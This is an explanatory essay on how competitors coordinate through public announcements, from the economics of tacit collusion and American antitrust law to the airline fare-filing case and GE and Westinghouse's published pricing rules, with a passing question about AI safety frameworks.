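# Public announcements as a means of coordination between competitors, from airline fare filings to AI safety frameworks

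## How competitors can coordinate without meeting

Firms can restrain competition among themselves without meeting. One firm publicly announces what it will do, or what it would do if its rivals acted in a certain way, and the rivals respond with announcements or actions of their own. Antitrust authorities have seen this practice mainly in markets where it raised prices or reduced output. In the best-known American case, airlines filed fares that had not yet taken effect and watched what other airlines filed in response. Some companies that build advanced AI models now publish safety frameworks, which describe the model capabilities that would lead the company to add safeguards or halt. This raises the question of whether rivals could use those frameworks in a similar way.

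The usual way to restrain competition is a cartel, in which firms meet in secret and agree on prices, output or market shares. Direct talk works best, but a record of it is usually enough to convict them. In *Collusion in Plain Sight* (2022), the economist Joseph Harrington describes how firms that try to coordinate through public announcements accept a lower chance of success in return for a better chance of escaping detection and conviction. If they succeed, the result is tacit coordination, in which rivals restrain competition through a mutual understanding reached without direct negotiation. Economists often call this tacit collusion, although it need not be collusion in the legal sense.

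### Four tasks

A firm that holds back from competing loses money in the short run, because its rivals can take the customers it leaves. The OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. through Press Announcements)* (2012), a background paper for competition officials, lists three things that rivals need to hold back together: a common policy, a way to monitor whether each firm follows it, and a way to enforce it. Reaching a common policy means both settling terms and signalling assent, because a proposal has no effect until the other firms show that they accept it.

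Valassis and News America were the only two suppliers of the coupon booklets that come folded inside American newspapers, and both had charged $6 per page per thousand booklets. Harrington recounts that Valassis raised its price in June 2001, News America did not follow, and Valassis backed down eight months later after losing market share. By 2004 prices had fallen below $5. On a conference call for financial analysts that July, Valassis's chief executive, Alan Schultz, offered terms by saying that the company would return to the $6 price and stop trying to enlarge its market share. He expected "concrete evidence" of News America's intentions to appear in the marketplace "in short order", so the rival knew how to show assent and knew that Valassis would be watching. He warned that if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, "we will go back to our previous strategy". There is no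 sign that News America accepted.

Most announcements do less than this. A published figure can settle terms by giving rivals a number to converge on, and a rival can signal assent with a matching announcement. Published prices or production plans help firms monitor each other's compliance, provided that firms act on what they publish. Firms also need to respond to breaches in a way that the offender can foresee. They can threaten a response in advance, as Schultz did, or simply respond quickly.

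### Why the speed of response matters

Suppose two firms face each other in the same market period after period. Each earns 10 a period if both hold back from competing, and 5 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 18. Competing while the other firm holds back is more profitable in a single period, but it may not be over many periods, because the other firm will stop holding back once it notices.

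Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, set out the standard way to weigh the quick gain against the later loss. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a firm cares about the future: one euro next period is worth d euros now, and one euro T periods away is worth d^T. To this one can add a detection lag of L periods, during which the defector earns 18 before its rival responds. After that both firms compete and earn 5 for good. The two courses are then worth:

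Hold back: 10 / (1 − d)

Defect: [18(1 − d^L) + 5d^L] / (1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good when 10 ≥ 18 − 13d^L, which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (18 − 10) / (18 − 5) ≈ 0.615.

The top of the fraction is the extra profit from defecting, and the bottom is how far the defector's profit falls once its rival responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the more patient the firms must be to keep coordinating. If a firm's patience depends only on the interest rate R, then d = 1/(1 + R), and each threshold gives the highest interest rate at which the firms can still coordinate.

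| Detection lag | Smallest d that sustains restraint | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.62 | 62% |
| 2 periods | 0.78 | 27% |
| 4 periods | 0.89 | 13% |

These rates are harder to meet when firms doubt that the market will last, because that doubt lowers d. If there is a 10 percent chance each period that an upheaval will wipe out the profits, firms facing a four-period lag can sustain collusion only at an interest rate below 2 percent. For this reason, Ivaldi and colleagues say that innovation makes collusion harder. More competitors also make it harder, since each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to take from rivals. In their basic model of identical firms and a one-period lag, d must be at least 1 − 1/n for n firms, which is one half with two firms and two thirds with three.

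If firms must announce every price change two weeks ahead and rivals can respond within a day, rivals will match a price cut before the first customer buys. The lag is then close to zero, d^L is close to 1, and the condition holds for almost any d. With a lag of a tenth of a period, for example, d need only exceed 0.01. Advance notice also protects a firm that wants to lead prices upward, because it can announce a rise and withdraw it if rivals do not announce the same. Harrington (2021) calls this a "costless form of price leadership" in the lecture slides *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*. Valassis, by contrast, had tried to lead by actually charging more, and it lost market share as a result.

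However, the lag shrinks only for departures that a firm has to announce. A secret discount still takes as long to discover as before. Duquesne and Brosse make this point about industries where suppliers publish list prices and then bargain with each buyer, in *Pro-competitive rationale of public price announcements*, an article from the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon. They argue that if the discounts vary widely and rivals cannot see them, competitors cannot use published list prices as a target or to check on one another.

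Even when firms could sustain restraint, they may never begin it. Two firms that compete in every period are also in a stable position, because neither gains by holding back alone, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which stable outcome an industry will reach. A statement might influence the outcome, but economists have long doubted that words alone can. They call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. The objection, as the OECD explains it, is that a firm will say whatever draws its rivals toward the outcome it likes best, so a sensible rival ignores the statement.

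The objection is strongest where the firm would gain by defecting anyway. In the example above, a promise to hold back is not credible if d^L is below 0.615, because the firm would break it. Above that level, the firm wants to hold back as long as its rival does, so it has a reason to keep its promise, and the statement can determine which of the stable outcomes both firms expect. The law can also give a firm a reason to be truthful in public. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies in the United States, observed that securities law forbids companies to mislead investors on important facts, and that News America may therefore have found Schultz's words on the call more credible than a private message.

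### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination . . . , or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read the three nouns together as requiring an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". High prices do not break this law unless they result from such an agreement.

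Firms often act alike because each observes the others and anticipates what they will do. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful by itself. When drivers sued the petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, the stations argued that a few isolated sellers with posted prices could keep those prices up without a secret meeting, by taking account of one another's likely reactions. A federal appeals court sided with the stations in 2011. Judges do not think such pricing is good for customers, but no court can sensibly order a firm to set prices while ignoring how its competitors will respond, as the law professor William Page explains in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017).

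A plaintiff therefore needs plus factors, which are evidence, beyond the parallel conduct itself, from which a court may infer an agreement. The OECD's examples include contacts between the firms, the absence of any outside cause such as a rise in input costs, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. Page thinks most plus factors prove little. A firm that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is acting against its own interest unless they do, whether the firms have conspired or are lawfully acting in parallel. That leaves evidence that the firms communicated, which some courts treat as the most important factor.

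In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a plaintiff must allege at the outset. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued four regional telephone companies, alleging that all of them obstructed new entrants in similar ways and that none competed in another's territory. The complaint also quoted the chief executive of one of the companies, Qwest, as saying that entering a neighbour's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court held that the complaint was insufficient because it needed "enough factual matter (taken as true) to suggest that an agreement was made". Parallel conduct with a bare assertion of conspiracy is not enough.

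Under the rule, the alleged facts must make it reasonable to expect that discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents, will turn up evidence of an agreement. The judge does not have to think that the plaintiff will probably win. Discovery in antitrust cases is very expensive, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not want defendants to settle weak claims just to avoid it. The Court noted that both sides accepted that it would be sufficient to allege that several competitors made complex, unprecedented changes to their pricing at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. Plaintiffs who survive this stage face a harder one, at which their evidence must tend to rule out independent action.

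The Court also wrote that an agreement may be "tacit or express", and judges disagree about what "tacit" covers. In 2010 a federal judge in Florida called the word a slip and insisted on an express agreement. Other courts hold that tacit agreements still count. Page would keep the category but limit it to cases where rivals tell one another their intentions, without exchanging promises and by means that do customers no good, and then show their assent by acting accordingly. His model case is a 1974 dinner at which an estate agent named Foley told his competitors that he was raising his commission from 6 to 7 percent and did not care what they did. Others indicated that they would do the same, and they began to over the following months. An appeals court upheld their criminal convictions although nobody had promised anything.

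Foley's guests were all competitors, and he was talking about the future. Page regards private statements about future conduct as the strongest evidence of agreement and public statements about current prices as the weakest. Public statements about future conduct fall in between. Courts usually assume that these statements help customers, and look further only when the setting or wording makes them private in practice.

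A firm can also violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act by inviting rivals to collude, that is, by proposing restraint to them, even if they never agree. The Commission used Section 5 against Valassis and obtained an order forbidding further invitations. Harrington complains that such cases have ended without penalties and so deter very little.

### Ordinary reasons for announcing

Companies speak in public for many reasons unrelated to restraining competition. Harrington names four main audiences: customers, suppliers, the capital market and competitors. Customers can plan purchases around a coming price change, and suppliers can prepare for a change in demand. Disclosure also lowers a company's cost of capital, because investors offer better terms when they know more about future profits. The OECD adds that public information saves buyers from searching, and that a firm looking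 for a partner in collusion would find a private message easier and more effective. The OECD is more suspicious of announcements that the firm can still withdraw, since customers cannot plan around a price that may never take effect.

An announcement of higher prices can be useful in its own right. Duquesne and Brosse compare it to a barometer because it warns buyers that supply is about to tighten, so that they can draw on stocks or arrange imports before a shortage. To test whether announcements serve this purpose, they propose checking when firms make them. Firms that are informing buyers about scarcity should make more announcements when the market is tightening, whereas the temptation to collude is greatest when excess supply and competition are driving prices down. The test is sensible where supply and demand are measurable, but it cannot settle every case, because a firm may be informing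 its customers and still hope that its rivals will act on the announcement.

### When an announcement amounts to collusion

Harrington tries to identify harmful announcements by their content, and considers only those that refer to rivals. Some of these describe how the firm will respond to a rival's actions. He would treat such a statement as an invitation to collude if it meets two conditions, even if investors were also listening. The firm's conduct must depend on something the rival can predictably influence, such as the rival's own price, and competition must suffer when both firms act in their own interest, assuming the statement is true.

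In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told analysts on a call that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not done so. Asked whether AirTran would follow Delta, he said he "would strongly consider it". Delta's staff had put the chance of AirTran matching a fee at 50 percent. At that probability, their middle estimate was a loss of about $46 million. After the call a Delta executive raised the chance to 90 percent, which changed the estimate to a small gain. Delta decided on the fee four days after the call and announced it in November, at $15 a bag. A week later AirTran announced the same fee with the same starting date.

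The effect of a rival's public remark can rarely be seen this exactly. AirTran's remark changed only Delta's belief about what AirTran would do, not the profits from any combination of fees. Passengers sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act and got past the pleading stage, but the courts ruled for the airlines because the two companies might have decided independently. Harrington disagrees with the ruling.

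In a second type of announcement, a company recommends what its rivals should do. In 2009, after the pork producer Smithfield had cut its output by 13 percent, its chief executive told investors that "somebody else has got to do something". Harrington, who has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in the pork litigation, would treat such remarks as if the company had made them privately to its competitors. He argues that everyone already knows a producer would like its rivals to produce less, so the remark is new information to investors only if it makes the rivals more likely to do so. He accepts that vague calls for restraint leave firms unsure how far to cut, and expects them to cut in small, cautious steps.

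The argument works well for pork but is weaker when a company has another audience in mind. A firm that urges its whole industry to hold back for safety reasons may be addressing legislators or the public, who are not among Harrington's four audiences. They could learn something from the statement even if no competitor changed course.

Forecasts of what rivals will do are even harder to judge, because investors have good reason to want them. Harrington would infer an invitation to coordinate only if the forecast cites no credible outside cause, the predicted conduct would restrain trade, and no firm would want to act that way unless the others did too. He knows of no documented case in which a forecast alone served as the invitation.

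He leaves out announcements in which a firm refers only to its own future prices, though he accepts that they can do harm. Such an announcement lets customers buy before a price increase, but also gives competitors time to decide whether to match it.

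## Airline fare filings: United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company

In the late 1980s, airlines in the United States announced their future prices through a computer database they jointly owned. The Department of Justice investigated the practice for three years and concluded that the airlines were using it to fix prices. On 21 December 1992, the department sued eight of them: Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, Trans World, United and USAir. It also sued the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which ran the database. The department announced the suit, which concerned an industry worth $40 billion a year, in *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992).

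The airlines denied breaking the law, and the case never went to trial. Most of the public evidence about the filings therefore comes from the government's court papers, which quote a few of the airlines' internal documents.

### The shared fare database

ATP collected and distributed fares for virtually every domestic airline. All eight defendants co-owned it, and several had seats on its board. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), which accompanied a proposed settlement, describes how the system worked. For each fare, an airline sent ATP a code (such as F for first class or Y for full coach), the price, the rules a buyer had to meet, such as booking in advance, and the permitted routings. It could also attach up to two footnotes. At least once every weekday, each airline submitted its changes and ATP distributed everyone's changes to all the airlines. A rival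 could usually see a new filing and respond within a day or two.

Airlines and travel agents both received this information. The airlines ran programs that sorted the filings into detailed daily reports, which they used to follow every competitor's current and planned fares across all routes and look for connections between them. Travel agents used computer reservation systems, which showed one pair of cities at a time, usually for a particular flight on a particular day, and did not display the codes that identified footnotes. An agent could find a fare for a customer but could not easily see that an airline was proposing to raise forty fares together.

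The department called the exchange "essentially private" even though ATP's data went to the whole travel trade. That description matters legally because courts are more suspicious of private statements than of public ones. Anne Bingaman, who headed the department's antitrust division, told reporters that proposals with the same footnote tag would appear on a printout "on every airline executive's desk across the country" (Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, 1994).

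### Ticket dates and footnote designators

A fare's first ticket date was the first day customers could buy it, and its last ticket date was the final day. An airline that wanted to raise prices could file higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away and put a last ticket date on the lower fares it planned to replace. A competitor that agreed would file the same increase on the same routes with the same date, while one that wanted a smaller increase, or an increase on other routes, would file that instead.

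These exchanges could go on for weeks. If the date was close and some airlines still disagreed, the others "rolled" it, or postponed it, to allow more time. *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the Department of Justice's notice of its second settlement, quotes a Continental employee's explanation that "the actual new levels can be delayed again and again" until all the participating carriers cooperated. Once every significant competitor had filed the same fares with the same date, the fares went up on that day. Until then no customer could buy the higher fare, so an airline lost no passengers by proposing it.

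Airlines used last ticket dates in much the same way to get rid of discounts. One airline put an end date on its own discount fares and let them expire if the others put the same date on theirs. If the others refused, the airline could postpone the date and keep selling the discount fares.

These dates were not binding. An airline could withdraw a fare before its first ticket date or keep selling a discount after its last one, which makes the filings a clear example of cheap talk. They could still be effective, because they showed each airline which fare and date the others had in mind. Rivals would also notice almost at once if an airline failed to raise its fares on the day.

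Each footnote had a label of letters or numbers, such as "A" or "32", called a footnote designator. The designator ordinarily identified the footnote that held a fare's ticket dates or travel dates. However, an airline could also put the same designator on all the fares it wanted to move together, to show competitors that they formed a single proposal. Airlines also used several designators for footnotes with identical contents, and designators for empty footnotes. The government could see no purpose in these practices except to draw competitors' attention to particular fares or to show that fares were connected.

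Those connections let the airlines trade fare increases on some routes for increases on others. Each airline tended to want high fares on routes to and from its hubs, the airports where it gathered connecting passengers, because it usually had a large market share there and made its best profits. It often preferred lower fares on other airlines' hub routes. Airline A might accept an unwanted increase on two routes if Airline B did the same on two others. Such a bargain would have been hard to propose without some way to link the routes, because there were thousands of city pairs and their fares changed constantly.

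Designators also helped the airlines punish one another without starting a general fare war. Competitors could easily see a fare cut, but they could not easily tell whether it was punishment for another airline's discount or a new attempt to win customers that itself called for punishment. Even a quick response does not enforce restraint if the offender does not know what it is for. An airline could mark a cut as retaliation by giving it the same designator, price and last ticket date as the fare it objected to. The OECD adds that punishment is more credible where the same firms meet in many markets, since a firm that cheats in one can be punished in all of them.

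### American and Delta on the Dallas–Chicago route

In April 1989, American offered discount fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, both of which were its hubs. Delta responded by deciding to offer the same discount on all its flights on the route, because demand for those flights was low. American wanted the discount limited to a few flights.

American responded by matching Delta's discount on all its own flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also refiled the original discount on only two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. Then it filed discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same prices, footnote designator and last ticket date as the Dallas–Chicago fares. According to the government, American was offering to withdraw the Dallas–Atlanta discounts if and only if Delta restricted its discount between Dallas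 and Chicago.

A Delta pricing employee noticed the matching prices and footnotes and called the Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta immediately withdrew its discount and filed a new one for two specific flights. American then withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. As a result, many travellers paid as much as $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

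The exchange covers all four tasks of coordination:

| Filing | Task |
|---|---|
| American files the discount for two flights only, with a future first ticket date | Settling terms |
| American puts an early last ticket date on its discount for all flights | Settling terms |
| American files linked discounts between Dallas and Atlanta | Responding to a breach |
| Delta replaces its discount with one for two flights | Signalling assent |
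| American sees Delta's new filing and withdraws the Dallas–Atlanta discounts | Observing compliance |

"Breach" is too strong a word for Delta's departure from the course American preferred, since the government did not allege that Delta had earlier agreed to limit the discount. An airline may also have ordinary reasons to match a competitor's discount for a few days. The Dallas–Atlanta fares are harder to explain that way, because American withdrew them as soon as Delta gave in. Delta's note shows that at least one of its employees understood the connection at the time, but not that Delta had promised anything.

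Most of the exchanges the government described involved more airlines. When one airline held out for a smaller increase, the others would cut fares in cities important to it and offer to restore them if it accepted the larger increase. If an airline wanted to raise only some of the fares in a proposal, the others sometimes refused to raise any until it agreed to raise them all.

### The two counts of the complaint

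The government brought two counts under section 1 of the Sherman Act. In the price-fixing count, it alleged that the airlines had made a series of agreements between April 1988 and May 1990 to raise fares, end discounts and tighten restrictions. Such agreements are illegal *per se*, so a court finds them unlawful without considering whether they had benefits. The government identified more than fifty such agreements, affecting hundreds of city pairs, from New York–Chicago to Klamath Falls–Tampa.

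In the other count, the government alleged that from April 1988 until the day of the suit, the airlines and ATP had an agreement to run the database in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy. Courts judge an agreement of this kind under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. For this count, the government did not need to prove that the airlines had agreed on any particular fare. It was enough to show that they had set up and used a facilitating practice together, and their joint ownership of ATP made that much easier.

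The distinction was useful because the government accepted that some coordination on fares was inevitable. Many routes had only a few airlines, and every airline had to publish its current fares to sell tickets. *Communication among Competitors*, an article by economists in the George Mason Law Review, asks what "agreement" means when no contract could be enforced in court. It finds the evidence more compelling if the outcome would have been very different without the agreement, but showing this requires an analysis of what would otherwise have happened. In the airline case, this meant separating the coordination that the ticket dates had added from what a few airlines would have achieved anyway by watching each other's fares.

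On the database count, the government also had to answer the claim that advance notice helped passengers. It replied that the ticket dates were wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases a fare was still available fifteen days or more after its last ticket date, and in 13 percent the airline withdrew it early. These figures seem to be the strongest evidence against the innocent explanation, because a passenger who relied on a last ticket date would have been misled more often than not. No defendant had a consistent policy on how much notice to give. The government argued that the airlines chose the length of notice based on how long they needed to reach agreement with one another, rather than how long customers needed to plan.

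Bingaman said the airlines' conversations through the filings were "just as direct and detailed" as those that conspirators traditionally held by telephone or in hotel rooms (Deseret News, *Airlines to Settle Price Fixing Charges*). A speaker at the Federal Trade Commission later called the lawsuit the first price-fixing case between competitors in cyberspace. Yet the Justice Department brought a civil suit rather than a criminal one. Until the late 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated fares, had required airlines to file price changes in advance for review. The department thought this history would make it hard to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines had intended to fix prices.

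### How much passengers lost

The best-documented estimate of the harm is also the narrowest, covering only 29 of the 400 markets affected by a single agreement. The economist Jonathan Baker estimated that passengers in those 29 markets overpaid by at least $11 million. If the other 371 markets had been similar, the agreement would have cost passengers about $150 million, but the government did not claim that they were similar.

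Bingaman gave a much larger figure of up to $1.9 billion for 1988 to 1992. She assumed an $8 increase on the millions of tickets that airlines sold in those years, which implies about 240 million tickets. She had said the increase was $8 "in some cases", so the total is better treated as an upper bound than a measurement. Even that total would be only about 1 percent of what passengers spent, if sales were near $40 billion in each of the five years.

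Other accounts of the settlement gave lower totals. The summary in MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994) puts the department's estimate at more than $1 billion, while Deseret News reported as much as half a billion. These estimates differ too widely to show much more than that a small increase per ticket could add up to a large sum.

The government's case brought passengers no refunds, because the department had no legal authority to seek them. Passengers had sued separately, and in March 1993 a federal judge in Atlanta approved a $458 million settlement, mostly in discount coupons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Approves Coupons for Air Travelers* (1993). The airlines admitted no wrongdoing in that settlement either. State and local governments received $40 million in fare discounts the following year, as The Virginian-Pilot's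 *Airlines Settle Dispute Over Alleged Price-Fixing* (1994) reported.

### What the decrees banned and allowed

On the day the government sued, United and USAir accepted a consent decree, a court order that ends a government suit on agreed terms without a finding of liability. Judge Stanley Harris (1993), in *United States of America v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al*, found that their decree was in the public interest, and it took effect on 1 November 1993. The other six airlines and ATP settled on nearly the same terms on 17 March 1994. Their decree became final that August and was to last ten years.

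The decrees banned first ticket dates completely and required any fare that an airline filed to be on sale. Airlines could use last ticket dates only in limited circumstances, mainly for publicly advertised sales. The 1994 decree also let an airline match the end date of a competitor's sale on the same route, or between airports within 100 miles of it. The airlines could no longer show one another codes that linked fares, including duplicate and empty footnotes.

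Government lawyers also tried to prevent some obvious substitutes. An airline might file a higher fare alongside a cheaper but otherwise identical one, then withdraw the cheaper fare once other airlines had done the same. The higher fare would be on sale, but customers would have no reason to buy it. The decrees prohibited fares that an airline intended "solely to communicate" its plans. They also barred the airlines from negotiating in any detail through press releases. An executive could still say in public that rising costs would probably push fares up, as long as the statement gave no dates and no amounts for particular routes.

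ATP also had to change its practices. It could not send a fare change to other airlines before sending it to the reservation systems, or update the airlines more often than those systems updated their own data. This stopped airlines from using ATP to negotiate over fares that the public could not yet see.

These rules left the airlines free to watch and respond to one another's actual prices. American refused to sign until it knew how far that freedom went, so its lawyer, Michael Doyle, sent the department a list of hypothetical cases. The department confirmed its answers in a January 1994 letter, which all the remaining defendants relied on when they agreed to settle.

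In one of Doyle's examples, Airline A raised fares by 10 percent on a Friday. On Saturday Airline B raised its fares on the same routes by 5 percent. By the end of Sunday both had withdrawn their increases. The next Friday Airline A raised its fares by 5 percent, Airline B matched it on Saturday, and both kept the new fares. The department said this was allowed even if it became a regular pattern.

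In another example, Airline A offered a $101 fare on a route important to Airline B. Airline B matched it and also offered a $101 fare on a route important to Airline A. A day later B withdrew both fares, and the day after that A withdrew its own. The department allowed this too. Apart from the ticket dates and footnotes, the exchange is very close to what American and Delta had done in 1989.

The department reasoned that these fares were really on sale. A customer could buy a $101 ticket, and an airline that raised its price on a Friday risked losing customers for at least 24 hours. The department accepted in the letter that such fares might still involve some communication. The distinction is workable because a court can check whether a fare was on sale more easily than it can decide why an airline filed it. But the decree mostly made proposals more expensive, and not by much, since an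 airline risked only a weekend of lost sales.

### Objections to the settlement

Tom Parsons, editor of *Best Fares*, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that airlines already filed increases at weekends, when business was very slow, and dropped them by Monday if other carriers had not followed. He thought the settlement would work only if it prohibited weekend increases. Con Hitchcock of Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that anyone could say whether passengers would save money.

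The public had sixty days to send formal comments on the 1994 decree, and only one person did. Michael London, a traveller from Texas who owned shares in one of the airlines, wrote that advance notice had helped him because his travel agent would search for reduced fares that were due to start later, and he would plan his trip around them. He was also disturbed by a newspaper report that the government doubted it could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and asked how the government could damage companies' reputations on that basis.

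Roger Fones, a section chief in the antitrust division, replied that airlines could still sell cheaper tickets for particular travel dates if the tickets were on sale immediately. He said that fares with future sale dates had changed too often to be useful, and that many had never gone on sale. A civil case required proof only that a violation was more likely than not, and Fones was confident that the government could "easily" have met that standard. The Department of Justice published the exchange in its second notice in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) and left the decree unchanged.

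Fones's answer on the evidence is legally convincing, although no court tested it. His answer on advance notice is less complete. The 54 percent error rate covered ticket dates in general, and the government gave no separate figure for announced price cuts, which London had been waiting for. London's letter suggests that at least some useful notice reached customers through travel agents. The decree gave up that notice to stop the airlines from negotiating fare increases, which was probably a good trade on the government's figures.

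American continued to defend the old system after it settled. Its general counsel, Anne McNamara, said that the practices had benefited travellers and were consistent with the law, "but litigation is expensive".

### What happened to fares

In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, the economist Amalia Miller (2010) tested whether the case had made any difference to passengers. She compared parts of the airline market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. This helps separate the effect of the case from changes in fuel prices or the general economy, as long as those changes affected both groups similarly.

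Prices in the more exposed markets fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Higher fares with fewer tickets sold look more like a return to restrained competition than a rise in demand, which would normally have increased sales.

Miller also examined multimarket contact, the degree to which the same airlines competed on many routes. Its importance declined and later recovered. This fits the government's account of how coordination worked, since an airline can punish a competitor on another route only if both fly there. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

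This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The airlines may have competed harder while the government was investigating them, whatever tools they had, and relaxed once the case was over. Or they may have needed time to learn how to coordinate without ticket dates. Bingaman said in March 1994 that the airlines had already changed their pricing practices voluntarily after the 1992 suit, so it is difficult to separate the effect of losing the tools from the effect of government scrutiny. Either way, the bans did not keep prices down, since prices rose while the decrees were in force.

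### American Airlines and the travel dates

In 2002 American began requiring passengers to book some of its fares further in advance, which amounted to a price increase for people who booked late. However, it set a first travel date in the future, so the stricter rule did not apply to anyone travelling before then. The government decided that American had broken the decree. The Department of Justice said in *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) that the date meant little or nothing to consumers but greatly reduced American's risk of losing passengers to airlines that had not adopted the rule.

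The 1994 decree had generally allowed travel dates, because passengers need to know when a summer or holiday fare applies. But government lawyers had warned as early as 1992 that airlines might begin using these dates to coordinate fare changes. American's filing gave it much of the advantage of a first ticket date, because it could show competitors the rule it wanted while risking few current sales.

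The department brought its contempt claim on 6 August 2004, four days before the decree was to expire. American paid $3 million to settle, including the cost of the investigation. The airline called the matter a "technical dispute" and admitted no wrongdoing, in a statement published in Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*. The penalty was small for an airline its size, but the settlement placed American under new restrictions for seven more years.

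The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) contains these restrictions. American could no longer use travel dates to start or match a fare increase, although it could still use them for seasons, holidays and special events. The order also barred American from using travel dates when it started or extended a "cross market initiative", which meant cutting a fare on a route important to a competitor because the competitor had either cut a fare on a route important to American or failed to match an American fare increase. The order did not otherwise ban such retaliation.

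### Coordination without ticket dates

Later evidence suggests that airlines kept restraining competition through the fares themselves. In 2013 the government sued to stop American and US Airways from merging, alleging that the older large airlines increasingly preferred "tacit coordination over full-throated competition". If United flew nonstop between two cities, American and Delta typically charged as much as United for a connecting flight on the same route, even though passengers usually value connecting flights less. American's executives wrote that these airlines "generally respect the pricing of the non-stop carrier".

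US Airways was the exception. It sold cheap connecting flights on routes where the others flew nonstop, and they responded by undercutting it on its own nonstop routes. These details come from the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States et al. v. US Airways Group, Inc. and AMR Corporation* (2013). The government feared that the merged company, with more nonstop routes to protect, would stop offering the cheap fares. It allowed the merger after the two companies agreed to give up gates and take-off and landing rights at several airports.

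Economic studies also suggest that airlines coordinate fares. Ciliberto's *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* reports that airlines whose routes overlap more set prices closer together and change them less often. Baker, whose estimate of passengers' losses the government had used in 1993, returned to the subject much later in *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement*. That paper cites a study that found higher fares on more than 1,000 routes because airlines with overlapping networks responded to one another's price changes across several routes. American and Delta, the two airlines in the Dallas–Chicago exchange, came close to cooperating perfectly on the routes they shared.

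The database has also remained under suspicion. At the trial over JetBlue's attempt to buy Spirit, the government said that airlines were "flashing" fares, which means adding a fare change to the database and quickly cancelling it. It alleged that JetBlue did this in February 2020 after noticing a cheaper Southwest fare between Boston and Baltimore. The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, said that the lower fare was a signal to the other airline to "back off and raise prices". A JetBlue pricing manager, Evan Jarashow, denied that his team had tried to send a signal, although he had earlier testified that pointing out a price difference "could be a reason" for such a filing. Air Freight News reported both sides' accounts in *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion*.

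This evidence does not establish whether the airlines needed ticket dates in 1988, but the dates probably allowed larger and more complicated bargains than a weekend of real fares could. Miller's results suggest that coordination returned after the settlement, when the main conditions for it were still present. A few airlines met on many routes, could see one another's current fares, and could retaliate within a day. A ban on advance announcements removes the cheapest way for airlines to settle terms, but it does much less to prevent them from monitoring compliance and responding to breaches, because they have to publish current fares to sell tickets.

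This is one reason to pay attention to mergers, which change how many airlines compete and where. It is also a reason to pay attention to any new source of information about competitors. Modi (2026) argues that airlines' pricing algorithms may now make collusion easier by letting airlines exchange nonpublic fare data. Modi thinks antitrust law alone cannot fully address the problem and suggests using the Department of Transportation's powers under the Federal Aviation Act.

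## Turbine generators: General Electric and Westinghouse publish their pricing rules

The airlines had to file a new proposal for every set of fares they wanted to change. In 1963, by contrast, General Electric (GE) published a rule for pricing all of its large turbine generators, the steam-driven machines that produce electricity in power stations. Its main rival, Westinghouse, gradually adopted almost the same rule.

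### Why the two firms struggled to keep prices up

The two companies could hardly meet to discuss prices, because the government had recently prosecuted the makers of electrical equipment for secretly fixing them. The manufacturers had started cutting their bids as soon as the investigation began, according to Time's *The Great Conspiracy*. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, had paid $34 per kilowatt for one generator, but the price of similar machines then fell to about $14, partly because of foreign competition. Customers could also sue for three times the overcharge. GE had paid $225 million in such claims and Westinghouse had set aside $110 million, as Time reported in *The High Cost of Price Fixing* (1965).

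The manufacturers settled the government's civil case over turbine generators with a consent judgment, *United States v. General Electric Company* (1962). It prohibited them from fixing prices, exchanging price information, submitting collusive bids and dividing up markets. Allis-Chalmers, one of the three largest makers, left the business on 1 January 1963, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co* (1965).

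That left two large firms in a market that was hard to enter and had no real substitutes, but they still had trouble avoiding low prices. Bonatti (2015), in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, a set of lecture slides from the MIT Sloan School of Management, points to how they sold generators. Public utilities held auctions with public bids, but private utilities negotiated confidential discounts from the price book, so each manufacturer often had to guess what the other was charging.

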